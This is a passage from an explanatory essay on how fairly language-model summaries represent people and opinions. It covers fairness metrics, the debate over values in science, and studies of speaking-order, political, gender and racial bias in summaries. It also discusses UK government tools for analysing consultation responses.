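Numbers in the text help more. The official could write, as a single point, "Eighty of the 100 responses support the lane because it would make cycling safer." The councillor would then know how popular the lane is, and the official could use the other four points for the other arguments. Even so, a reader who skims might see three objections and one argument in favour, and conclude that most residents oppose the lane.

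The rules also depend on how the official defines the groups. If the five people who reported the hazard count as opponents, the headcount rule gives the opponents one point and the other group four, and the hazard is one of four arguments that could fill the opponents' point. If each argument counts as a group, equal shares become 1, 3 and 1.

The headcount summary would pass a swap test. If the hazard affected joggers instead of blind people, the rule would still omit it, because it treats every group of five alike, however serious their message. The omission therefore isn't inclusion bias in Steen and Markert's sense. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that, in practice, models consistently represent minority opinions less well.

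### Proportional representation and coverage

Programs that copy whole sentences can apply a fairness rule directly. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes one that searches for the best set of posts that meets a fairness requirement. When a language model rewrites its sources, a researcher has to work out whose content each sentence contains before applying such a rule.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, did this by comparing the words of a summary with the text from each group. They distinguished ratio fairness, where a group's share of the summary matches its share of the source, from equal fairness, where all groups get the same share. Their experiments used ratio fairness, which other researchers call proportional representation, but they said this didn't make it more important. If p is a group's share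 of the source, q its share of the summary and r the number of groups, then

unfair error rate = (1/r) × sum over the groups of max(0, p − q)

Only shortfalls count toward the error. If all the responses about the cycle lane are equally long, the 4/1/0 summary has one shortfall, the 0.05 that belongs to the hazard, so its error is 0.05/3, or about 0.02.

A second measure classifies a summary as unfair if any group's q is below 0.8 × p, and as fair otherwise. For the cycle lane, supporters would need at least 64% of the points, opponents 12% and the hazard 4%. Every five-point summary fails, because it would need at least four points for supporters, one for opponents and one for the hazard, which makes six. A six-point summary with that split would pass.

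Zhang and colleagues' main result is that about three quarters of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair to at least one group of reviewers, with groups defined by star rating. Some of this unfairness may have been unavoidable in summaries of that length. Summaries written by people were unfair more often than GPT-3.5's on both Amazon and Yelp reviews, according to two of the three methods of matching words to groups.

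*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) measures how far a summary is from equal shares using the equality gap, the largest group's share of the summary minus the smallest group's. Proportional and equal shares differ only when the groups in the source differ in size.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that proportional representation ignores repetition. If most reviews of a hotel praise the view, a proportional summary has to praise the view several times. They count how many sources a statement covers, so one sentence about the view can represent all the reviews that mention it. Their measure, Equal Coverage, works as follows:

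1. A language model splits the summary into single facts, and a program removes repeats.
2. Another model estimates, for each source and each fact, the probability that the source supports the fact.
3. The average of these probabilities over a group's sources is that group's coverage, c(group). The average over all the sources is c(all).
4. The score is the average difference between the two:

Equal Coverage = (1/K) × sum over the K groups of |c(all) − c(group)|

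A lower score means a fairer summary. In the 4/1/0 summary, the four points about safety collapse into one, which leaves two facts, say safety and parking. Each supporter backs one of the two, so the supporters' coverage is 0.5. Only five of the 15 opponents mentioned parking, so the opponents' coverage is 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.17. The coverage of the people who reported the hazard is 0. Coverage over all 100 responses is 0.425. The three groups differ from that by 0.075, 0.258 and 0.425, which average 0.25. In the 1/3/1 summary, everyone backs exactly one of the five facts, so every group has a coverage of 0.2 and the score is 0.

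| Summary | Unfair error rate | Equality gap | Equal Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1/0 | **0.02** | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2/2/1 | 0.13 | **0.20** | 0.03 |
| 1/3/1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.00** |

Lower scores are better in every column, and a different summary scores best on each measure. A company could therefore choose almost any of these summaries and cite a published measure of fairness to justify the choice.

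Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with proportional representation on 25 sets of product reviews where the two measures disagreed. Human judges agreed with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in eight. But the judges had to list every unique opinion in the reviews before rating the summary, which may have encouraged them to think of fairness as coverage.

Equal Coverage also has a weakness. It would give a perfect score to a summary that contained nothing any resident had said, because that summary would cover every group equally, at zero. This may be why sentences picked at random scored as well as or better than all 13 language models on each of Li and colleagues' five collections. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) avoids this problem by defining coverage for one side of a debate as the number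 of that side's key points in the summary divided by the number in the source. For the opponents of the cycle lane, the first summary in the table scores 1/3, the second 2/3 and the third 1, and an irrelevant summary scores 0. The score shows how much of one side's case is missing, but not how to divide the space between sides.

A score for single summaries can also miss a pattern across many. Suppose one model leans slightly towards negative reviews in all its summaries, while another leans equally far towards negative reviews in half and positive reviews in the other half. Both have the same average Equal Coverage. Li and colleagues added Coverage Parity, which averages each group's differences over all the summaries before removing the plus and minus signs, so only the second model's errors cancel out. This helps in judging a model, but someone who reads only one of the second model's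 summaries still gets a lopsided one.

By this measure, most of the models gave too much weight to negative product reviews, left-leaning tweets and right-leaning news articles. The fairest model was Gemma 2 27B by Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B by Coverage Parity. Huang and colleagues tested 13 somewhat newer open models on political news with five measures, and no family of models did well on all five. Anyone who claims that one model is fairer than another therefore has to say which measure they used.

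### Can a summary be neutral?

The hundred responses don't determine which rule to use. Philosophers have argued about whether scientists can do their work without making ethical judgements, which is a similar problem.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An official who leaves the hazard to blind people out of a summary takes the same kind of risk. Five responses out of 100 would be too few to mention if they were about the colour of the signs, but when someone could get hurt, even one might be enough.

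Rudner gave little weight to a more obvious argument that scientists use values when they choose which problems to study. Critics could answer that this choice comes before the science begins. That answer is much weaker for summaries, because choosing what to include is a large part of writing one.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument from accepting hypotheses to choosing methods, describing data and interpreting results. People who use the research never see many of these decisions, so they can't weigh the risks for themselves. But Douglas held that values can only help researchers decide how much evidence is enough, and can't serve as evidence. The danger to blind people is a good reason to include the hazard, but it isn't a reason to report that forty people raised it.

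Opponents of this view want scientists to report the strength of the evidence and let others decide what to do. As Ohnesorge (2020) recounts in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that researchers can avoid value judgements by stating their uncertainty. The official could similarly print the number of people who made each argument and let the council weigh them. This is good practice, but someone still has to decide whether the bus stop gets its own line or goes under "other comments". Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for people who advise policy makers. According to Ohnesorge, one of Steele's objections to Betz's approach is that standard confidence scales are too coarse to convey the risks properly. The same objection applies to a five-point summary, which is even coarser.

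If values are unavoidable, though, it is harder to say what is wrong with a self-serving summary. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who lets values into the justification of hypotheses must also accept some plainly bad practices, such as skewing results to suit a funder. By the same reasoning, a council that wants its cycle lane could omit the hazard and justify this by saying that it values cycling.

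In *Bias and values in scientific research*, Wilholt (2009) doubts that anyone can separate science from all outside values, but still thinks that preferences make some research defective. Wilholt considers a researcher biased when they break a standard of their research community to make a preferred result more likely. Nobody can prove that one balance of risks is correct, but researchers who share a standard can trust each other's results. One of Wilholt's cases is bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen. Industry-funded researchers kept testing it on a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen.

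Suppose the council announces before the consultation that its summary will list each distinct argument once, with the number of people who made it. If the official reads the responses and then switches to headcount to leave out the hazard, the summary is biased, even though headcount would have been a defensible rule to announce. The bias comes from changing the rule to get that result, so a summary can be selective without being biased, even if its rule reflects values.

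An agreed rule can still be a bad one. Ohnesorge objects that industry may benefit from a flawed convention that everybody follows, so researchers should treat conventions as provisional and test them. If the council always uses headcount, an official who omits the hazard breaks no rule. But the council could give such summaries to its engineers and count how many known hazards the engineers miss, much as Sparck Jones proposed testing summaries on librarians. If they kept missing hazards, the rule would not be neutral enough for designing roads, though it might be fine for reporting how popular the roads are.

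None of the three rules considers whether an argument is true, either. If the residents who expected slower buses had misread the map, the 1/3/1 summary would still give their argument a fifth of its space. Fisher, Appel and colleagues warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that presenting opposing views as equals can make weak ones look credible. They argue that AI systems can't be completely neutral about politics but can come closer to it, and the example supports that view. Choosing a rule requires a value judgement, but once the council has announced its rule, people who disagree about the cycle lane can check whether the official followed it. If the official only asks a language model to summarise the responses, there is no rule to check the summary against, so the prompt has to state one.

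## Whose opinions survive when many are summarised together?

In the cycle-lane consultation, five residents out of 100 warned of the danger to blind people at the bus stop. If a language model summarises the responses without a stated rule and leaves out this warning, it might have done so because the warning was rare, because of where it appeared in the input, or because the model tends to leave out arguments of that sort however many people make them. Only the last would be a bias against the opinion itself. A single summary can't show which explanation applies, so researchers have to compare many summaries, and most of their studies can rule out only some of the explanations.

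### Tracing speakers through parliamentary debates

A parliamentary transcript names every speaker, so researchers can check how a summary treats each person's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues did this for 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, each summarised every debate in English, once from the official English translation and once from the original mixture of languages.

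Automatic scores usually compare a whole summary with its whole source, which can miss serious mistakes about who said what. The team showed this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the plan a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. When a summary swapped John's and Paul's positions, its BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, fell only from 0.79 to 0.72. The team therefore scored each speaker separately:

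1. Another model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and writes down everything the summary attributes to one speaker.
2. A program uses BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with the speech the person actually gave.

Swapping the two positions now lowered the average score from 0.77 to 0.50, and leaving out Ringo lowered it to 0.51. Three experts checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and judged them accurate 96% of the time. But a fair paraphrase of the doughnut debate scored only 0.56, so heavy rewording of a speech can also produce a low score.

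The team used the two parts of BERTScore, recall and precision, to separate omission from invention. Recall is low when the reconstruction leaves out much of the speech, and precision is low when it contains things the speaker didn't say.

### Speaking order, language and party

To measure the effect of speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

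Here p is the expected score and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end. The squared term allows the curve to dip in the middle. For Sonnet 4, the published coefficients give −0.174 − 4.410 × 0.5 + 3.311 × 0.25 = −1.55 for a speaker in the middle, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
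|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and omitted many in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers much more evenly. The models favoured opposite ends of the same debates, so the role of opening speakers can't explain the whole pattern, though they often introduce the proposal and a good summary might well give them more room.

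Speakers of less common languages also fared worse, though language mattered less than speaking order. The team grouped languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had seen in training. The gap appeared even when a model summarised only the official English translation. Some of it may therefore come from the translators, who often worked through a third language, or from the program that compared English reconstructions with the original speeches.

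To compare parties, the researchers estimated scores for speakers in the middle of a debate, so that speaking order wouldn't distort the result. Both Claude models represented left-of-centre groups better than others. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning the summaries left out more of what the other groups said but didn't clearly misrepresent them more often. Rarity probably doesn't explain this, because the largest group in the Parliament was the centre-right European People's Party. However, the comparison accounted only for party and speaking order. If left-of-centre members gave shorter speeches or made more specific proposals, even a summariser with no political leaning might cover them better.

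The simplest remedy, telling the model to give all speakers equal attention, didn't reduce the effect of speaking order in any model. GPT-5's scores fell, from 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle. Splitting the work into steps worked better. A model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then wrote one summary of all the issues, one of all the positions and so on, and merged them. With this method, Sonnet 4's expected score for a middle speaker rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while its score for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

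A shorter version of the method, which merged the summaries of speeches directly, widened the gap between speaking positions with the two small models. Phi-4's expected score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while its score for a middle speaker stayed at 0.08. Neither version removed the differences by language or party. Phi-4's preference for left-of-centre groups could be measured only with the step-by-step methods, because its ordinary summaries left out too many speakers from every party.

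### Minority opinions in public deliberations

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers collected opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, vaccination and tipping. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their opinion, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

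The researchers used 3,600 of these sets of ratings to train a judge, a small language model that reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's ratings. On the remaining 900, the correlation between the judge's predictions and people's ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 is too low to rely on a single score, but random errors mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of opinions.

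The team then used the judge to score summaries by 18 models, and defined minority opinions in two ways. In one, a program converted each opinion into a list of numbers and picked out the 10% least like their neighbours. Averaged over the ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower for representation than the rest on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly three tenths of a point on the original five-point scale. All the models showed a similar gap. Groups of the same size chosen at random differed from the rest by only 0.001.

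For the other definition, the researchers asked 2,000 new participants, 1,000 on each of two questions, whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. The two definitions picked out mostly different people. One participant who felt in the minority had written that judging the tariffs would take more data, a view many others shared. The program picked out someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha but didn't feel unusual.

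The study is good evidence that unusual opinions fare worse in summaries, but it doesn't show that models treat them unfairly. The random groups rule out group size as the cause, but not the rarity of the opinions. A summary of 1,000 opinions has to omit most details that only one person mentions, and some of these, such as the kombucha, would matter to few policymakers. The researchers had no human-written summaries for comparison, so we don't know how much of the gap a careful person would have avoided. The judge might also give unusual opinions lower scores because its training data contained few like them.

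Input order made no clear difference in one test. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, and the scores didn't consistently rise or fall with an opinion's position in the list. An earlier abstract of the paper warned of bias from input order, and its current introduction still mentions it, but this test doesn't support the warning.

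The result is compatible with the one from the European Parliament. An opinion in the middle of a list still counts as represented if the summary takes the same point from somebody else, but Cunningham and colleagues gave credit only when a summary attributed the point to the right speaker. A bad position in the order is therefore likely to harm people most when they need to appear by name or when nobody else makes their argument.

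### Do summaries lean to the left?

*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) tested GPT-2, BART and T5, which were already old and small by then, on opinions from social media. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these models favoured left-of-centre positions. Later tests have only partly replicated this result, which is now mainly of historical interest.

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, tested four models from 2023 on 20,344 news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. For each article, a model wrote one summary from a Democratic viewpoint, one from a Republican viewpoint and one neutral summary. The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to tell the partisan summaries from the neutral ones. Their index is

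P = (how well a classifier separates Democratic from neutral) − (how well it separates Republican from neutral)

For example, if a classifier is right 80% of the time about the Democratic summaries and 84% about the Republican ones, P is −4 points. A negative value means the neutral summaries were harder to tell apart from the Democratic ones than from the Republican ones. The average was negative on all five issues, from −2.1 points on LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6 on guns, and the most extreme result was −9.5, also on guns. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024), a longer version of the paper, adds that the size of the lean varied by model as well as by issue.

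One supposedly neutral summary of an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at New Mexico schools called for stricter gun laws. That is a clear failure, but the index is harder to interpret because it compares a model's neutral summaries with those the same model writes as a Democrat and as a Republican. If the model exaggerated when it wrote as a Republican, its neutral summaries would look closer to the Democratic ones even if they were balanced.

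The four models also described each party in similar stock terms. Their vocabularies overlapped by 55% for the Democratic summaries and 52% for the Republican ones. On healthcare, the models repeatedly used "universal coverage" and "affordable care" for Democrats, and "free market solutions" and "personal responsibility" for Republicans. This suggests a risk in asking a model for "the Republican view". If a Republican opposes a health bill because it would close a rural hospital, the summary might give free markets as the reason instead, and a second model might well make the same substitution. The researchers had asked for partisan summaries, so the overlap doesn't show how a neutral summary would describe either party.

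Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite lean in newer open models. They gave 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles about the same events, in random order. A classifier estimated the political leaning of the summaries. An even split would give each group 33%, but right-leaning content made up 38 to 66% and centrist content only 4 to 22%. The right had the largest share in ten of the 13 models. The three exceptions were all small, but equally small Llama models leaned right, so size alone can't explain the difference.

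These figures depend heavily on the classifier. If it tends to label ordinary news prose as right-leaning and seldom labels anything as centrist, even a perfect summary would look biased. Centrist content came out low in all 13 models, from three companies, which could be a sign of this. The researchers also labelled each article by its publisher, although a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral report.

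The kind of source may matter as much as the model, since most models in Li and colleagues' tests favoured left-leaning tweets but right-leaning news articles. The studies also measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues looked at how much of a speech reached the summary, while Vijay and colleagues looked at wording. Together, the studies give good reason to expect summaries to lean politically, but not always in the same way. None of them included a model released in 2026.

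### How government tools sort thousands of responses

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help analyse the responses. Consult first reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. Officials see how often each theme occurs instead of a written summary, but a view can still be left out if the list has no theme for it.

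Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the first test on a live consultation, about the regulation of cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Six reviewers saw the themes that Consult had assigned to each answer and corrected them where necessary. The evaluators measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

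Suppose Consult assigned an answer about the cycle lane to "safety" and "parking", and a reviewer added "cost". Both of Consult's themes were right, so its precision is 1. It found only two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. The average F1 in the Scottish test was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of cases. The ranking of themes by frequency also changed little, with themes moving about one place or less on average for every question.

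Consult did much worse with views outside its list of themes. It could label an answer "Other" if the list didn't cover the reason, but it did so only 47 times, compared with 793 for the reviewers. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", so Consult had missed reasons that some people gave. The reviewers said they sometimes chose "Other" by mistake, or just to mark a negative answer. They also noticed that most of the missing themes had been on an earlier, longer list, so Consult had found many of these views and then lost them when it condensed the themes.

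Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test on a consultation about health and disability benefits. The average F1 score between Consult and a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The evaluators concluded that Consult was more consistent with people than people were with each other.

That comparison favours the tool, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer. Suppose Consult gets 40 out of 100 answers wrong, and two reviewers each correct a different 20. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on 80 answers, but they agree with each other on only 60. Consult would look more reliable than the reviewers, even though it got 60 answers right and they each got 80.

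The benefits test also included an equality check, which found no meaningful difference. Reviewers marked 4.41% of answers from disabled people as "None of the above", compared with 4.39% for people without a disability, and the F1 scores were almost the same. This is reassuring about one group, but it doesn't show that rare opinions survive. When the evaluators checked whether corrections changed the ranking of themes, they excluded any theme that fewer than 5% of answers mentioned. The hazard to blind people, which five out of 100 responses mentioned, would only just have been included.

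Consult did less well at first on responses from a campaign website. Its F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was only 0.48. In a later round with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. Policy experts may have improved the themes between the rounds, but the large jump also suggests that the scores depend a good deal on how the evaluators set up the review.

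Officials have used Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. According to Cabinet Office figures in Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), Consult's results in this review matched those of human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

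### What a blind test changes

The Department for Transport has a similar tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute and based on Google's Gemini models. The department has rolled it out for its own consultations, as Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is especially useful because it includes blind tests, in which the analysts worked without seeing the tool's answers:

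| | Blind | Reviewers saw the tool's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning themes to answers | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The reviewers' exposure to the tool's answers may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of test used different questions and newer models analysed some of the live consultations. But the Scottish and benefits evaluations of Consult used only the more lenient kind, in which reviewers saw the tool's answers. In the blind tests, the tool missed 41 of the 165 themes that people had found. About half of the themes it proposed had no match in the human lists. These could have been inventions, trivial points or real views that the analysts had overlooked, and the tests couldn't show which.

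Two features of the transport tool address the reasons a view can get lost. It analyses the responses several times in different random orders, so that no response is always in a bad position. It also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy. In live use, reviewers kept or added 749 of these, and the tool had found 90% of them by itself. But the blind test covered only the main themes, and reviewers are unlikely to notice a rare point that the tool missed, because they read only a sample. If five people out of 10,000 report a hazard and an official reads 200 random responses, there is about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that the sample includes none of the five.

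Purely human analysis has the same weakness. Under the department's guidance, analysts draw up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and in large consultations they sometimes never read the rest. A tool that reads everything could find rare views that people would miss. People also disagree about the responses they do read. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes only 62% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on reviews, human summaries were not reliably fairer than GPT-3.5's.

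### Rare, badly placed or disfavoured?

These studies differ in how well they can separate the three explanations for a lost view:

| Finding | Rare? | Badly placed? | Disfavoured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-of-centre speakers fare better (Cunningham and colleagues) | Unlikely | No, after adjustment for speaking order | Possible, but their speeches may differ in other ways |
| Unusual opinions fare worse (*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*) | Probably | No sign of it | Unknown |
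| Centrist news loses ground (Huang and colleagues) | No, the inputs were balanced | No sign of it | Yes, if the classifier is right |
| Views end up outside the list of themes (Makinson and colleagues) | Probably | Not tested | Unknown |

Huang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of content. They used equal numbers of articles from the left, centre and right, so rarity can't explain their results, and changing which group came first made no significant difference. Their weak point is the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues had a better measure because they traced each contribution to a named person, but they had to use the debates as they were. Vijay and colleagues summarised one article at a time, so their results concern slanted wording and can't explain why one person's view disappears when many are summarised together.

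Researchers can't run a swap test on opinions, but they can vary how many people hold each one. For the cycle lane, one set of responses could have 80 supporters and 15 opponents, and another could have 15 supporters and 80 opponents, with each set summarised in many random orders. If the smaller side were underrepresented equally in both sets, rarity would be the cause. If 15 opponents got less coverage than 15 supporters, the model would be treating the two opinions differently. Comparing the random orders would show how much the order of responses contributed. None of these studies reversed the majority in this way.

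## Do summaries describe people differently by gender or race?

An experimenter can easily turn a record about Mrs Smith into one about Mr Smith and compare the summaries, though this kind of swap test doesn't work for opinions. Using a swap test, Steen and Markert found little difference in how often news summaries mentioned men and women. A summary about one person will mention that person whatever their gender, but the facts the model keeps and how it words them can still differ.

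### Care records with the gender changed

When an older person in England needs help with daily life, a social worker writes a description of their needs. Care services in the US and UK now use language models to summarize such notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) uses real descriptions from a London council, written between 2010 and 2020 about people whose average age was 82.

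Rickman had Llama 3 rewrite each description with the gender reversed, and discarded pairs whose versions differed in number of sentences or words per sentence. Rickman also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because reversing the gender would have changed the situation. This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, so each model wrote 3,702 summaries about women and 3,702 about men. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and two small open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B.

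Llama 3 showed no significant difference in tone, topics or individual words. Its counts of physical health terms, for example, were 13,696 for women and 13,618 for men. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most:

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 | +5% |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8% |
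| "unable" | 276 | 373 | +35% |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 | +59% |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 | 18 times as many |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 | −37% |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 | −46% |

The average difference in health terms is small, about one extra physical health term in every five or six summaries of men. The differences in wording are proportionally larger, but some of the words are rare. For example, "complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the summaries about men and at most 2.8% of those about women.

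Some pairs differ much more than these averages. From one record, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the same record was about a woman, Gemma wrote that she was independent "despite her limitations" and could maintain her personal care. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's summary called them "subsequent health complications".

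Gemma could have produced such gaps by leaving out women's illnesses or by inventing men's. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary contained a diagnosis that wasn't in the source, so the gaps came mainly from omission. Gemma also tended to open women's summaries with a phrase like "The text describes", and men's by referring directly to the man. Opening with "The text describes" might make the summaries less detailed, because it uses up words and leads naturally to a list of topics, but Rickman didn't test this.

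Two programs that rate tone from 0 to 1 scored Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, by 0.007 and 0.042. This could disadvantage women, because councils allocate care by need and a cheerful summary can make someone's needs look smaller. A manager who relied on these summaries might act faster for men or offer them more care. Rickman expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some of this, but not all. The risk to services is plausible, but the study didn't measure it because it compared texts and didn't follow anyone's care.

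Statistical tests can also miss a difference that matters. BART ended one woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left it out of the man's summary. A social worker who read that sentence might well treat her differently, yet BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few to rule out chance.

### Life stories and a model's "positionality"

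Psychologists who study how people make sense of their lives read long interviews and look for themes. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model does some of that reading. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B summarised interviews with 154 Black and white Americans who had described their lives as the chapters of a book. Each summary was five to seven sentences long and focused on how the person finds meaning in life. The models also listed each person's core values. The team couldn't test large commercial models because the interviews were too private to send to a company's servers.

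The researchers made two comparisons:

1. They measured how each summary differed from its interview in meaning, in emotional language, and in how warm and competent the wording sounded. Then they checked whether these changes were larger for Black women, Black men, white women or white men.
2. They gave the model the same interview again with one added sentence, which stated the person's race and gender, and counted how often each core value appeared with and without it.

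In the first comparison, the summaries raised the apparent competence of white men the most, and all three models made Black men sound warmer. This matches an old stereotype of Black people as warm but less capable. However, the groups may have told different kinds of stories, and some kinds may change more than others when a model shortens them.

The second comparison is better evidence of bias because the interview stays the same. When told that the speaker was a Black man, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women.

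Social scientists use the word "positionality" for the way a researcher's background affects what they find in other people's stories, and many papers include a statement about it. A model has no life history to describe, so Subbiah and colleagues propose a "positionality portrait", a chart of how a model's summaries shift for each group. The portraits show which shifts are statistically significant, but not how large they are. The researchers say that many of the shifts are small and that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

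Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. Llama 3.1 8B's summaries made white people seem more competent than Black people (3.67 versus 2.79 on a four-point scale). The gap was at most 0.13 for the other two models. The raters found racial stereotypes in 8 to 21% of the summaries of Black people, depending on the model, and in none of those of white people. They found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men (25 to 33%) than of women (8 to 12%). But the eight interviews included only two people for each combination of race and gender, so one person's unusual life could account for much of a gap.

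One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, which a model wrongly summarized as "hatred for white people". Another man talked about doing well at school before family troubles and addiction, but according to the summary his whole life had revolved around addiction. The raters also noticed that models skipped or played down painful events, such as a brother's death.

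### Is it the name or just chance?

A model can write two different summaries of the same text, so a difference between the summaries for "Mr Smith" and "Mrs Smith" may have nothing to do with gender. Rickman reduced this problem by averaging over thousands of summaries. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) measured the random variation directly. They built 1,073 artificial résumés, gave each one names typical of eight combinations of race and gender, and had four models write nearly a million summaries. They ran every name twice to measure how much summaries varied when the name stayed the same.

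Each summary had three sentences of facts and one that assessed how well the applicant suited a job. The facts stayed largely the same. The average length differed between groups by less than one token, and the average tone by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But in the assessment, the three open models made large changes more often when the name changed than when it stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no such difference. For a chief executive's job, Llama credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's and with "staff management" when it was a Black man's.

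In 72 to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced a large change in the assessment, running the same name twice also produced a large change, so names mostly affected assessments that were already unstable.

The team then had GPT-4o-mini score applicants from 1 to 10. When it read the résumés, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When it read only Gemma's assessments, no group had an advantage on average, but the same résumé's scores differed by two points or more between names in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the résumés and 5.9% for the full summaries. An auditor who compared only group averages would have approved the assessments, even though an applicant's score could still depend on the name. Some of that spread would probably have appeared even if the name had stayed the same.

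Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, compared résumé summaries by six models, including GPT-4o, on qualities such as tone and reading ease. They found almost no significant differences by gender. The share of tests that found a significant difference by race ranged from zero for Command-R to about 17% for Mixtral 8x7B. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were, and with enough summaries, a test can detect a difference of even a fraction of a word.

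### Notifications that fill in a missing detail

Apple Intelligence automatically summarises notifications and messages on iPhones, iPads and Macs. The nonprofit AI Forensics audited the model behind it in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), using a framework that Apple (2025) introduced for app developers to access the model.

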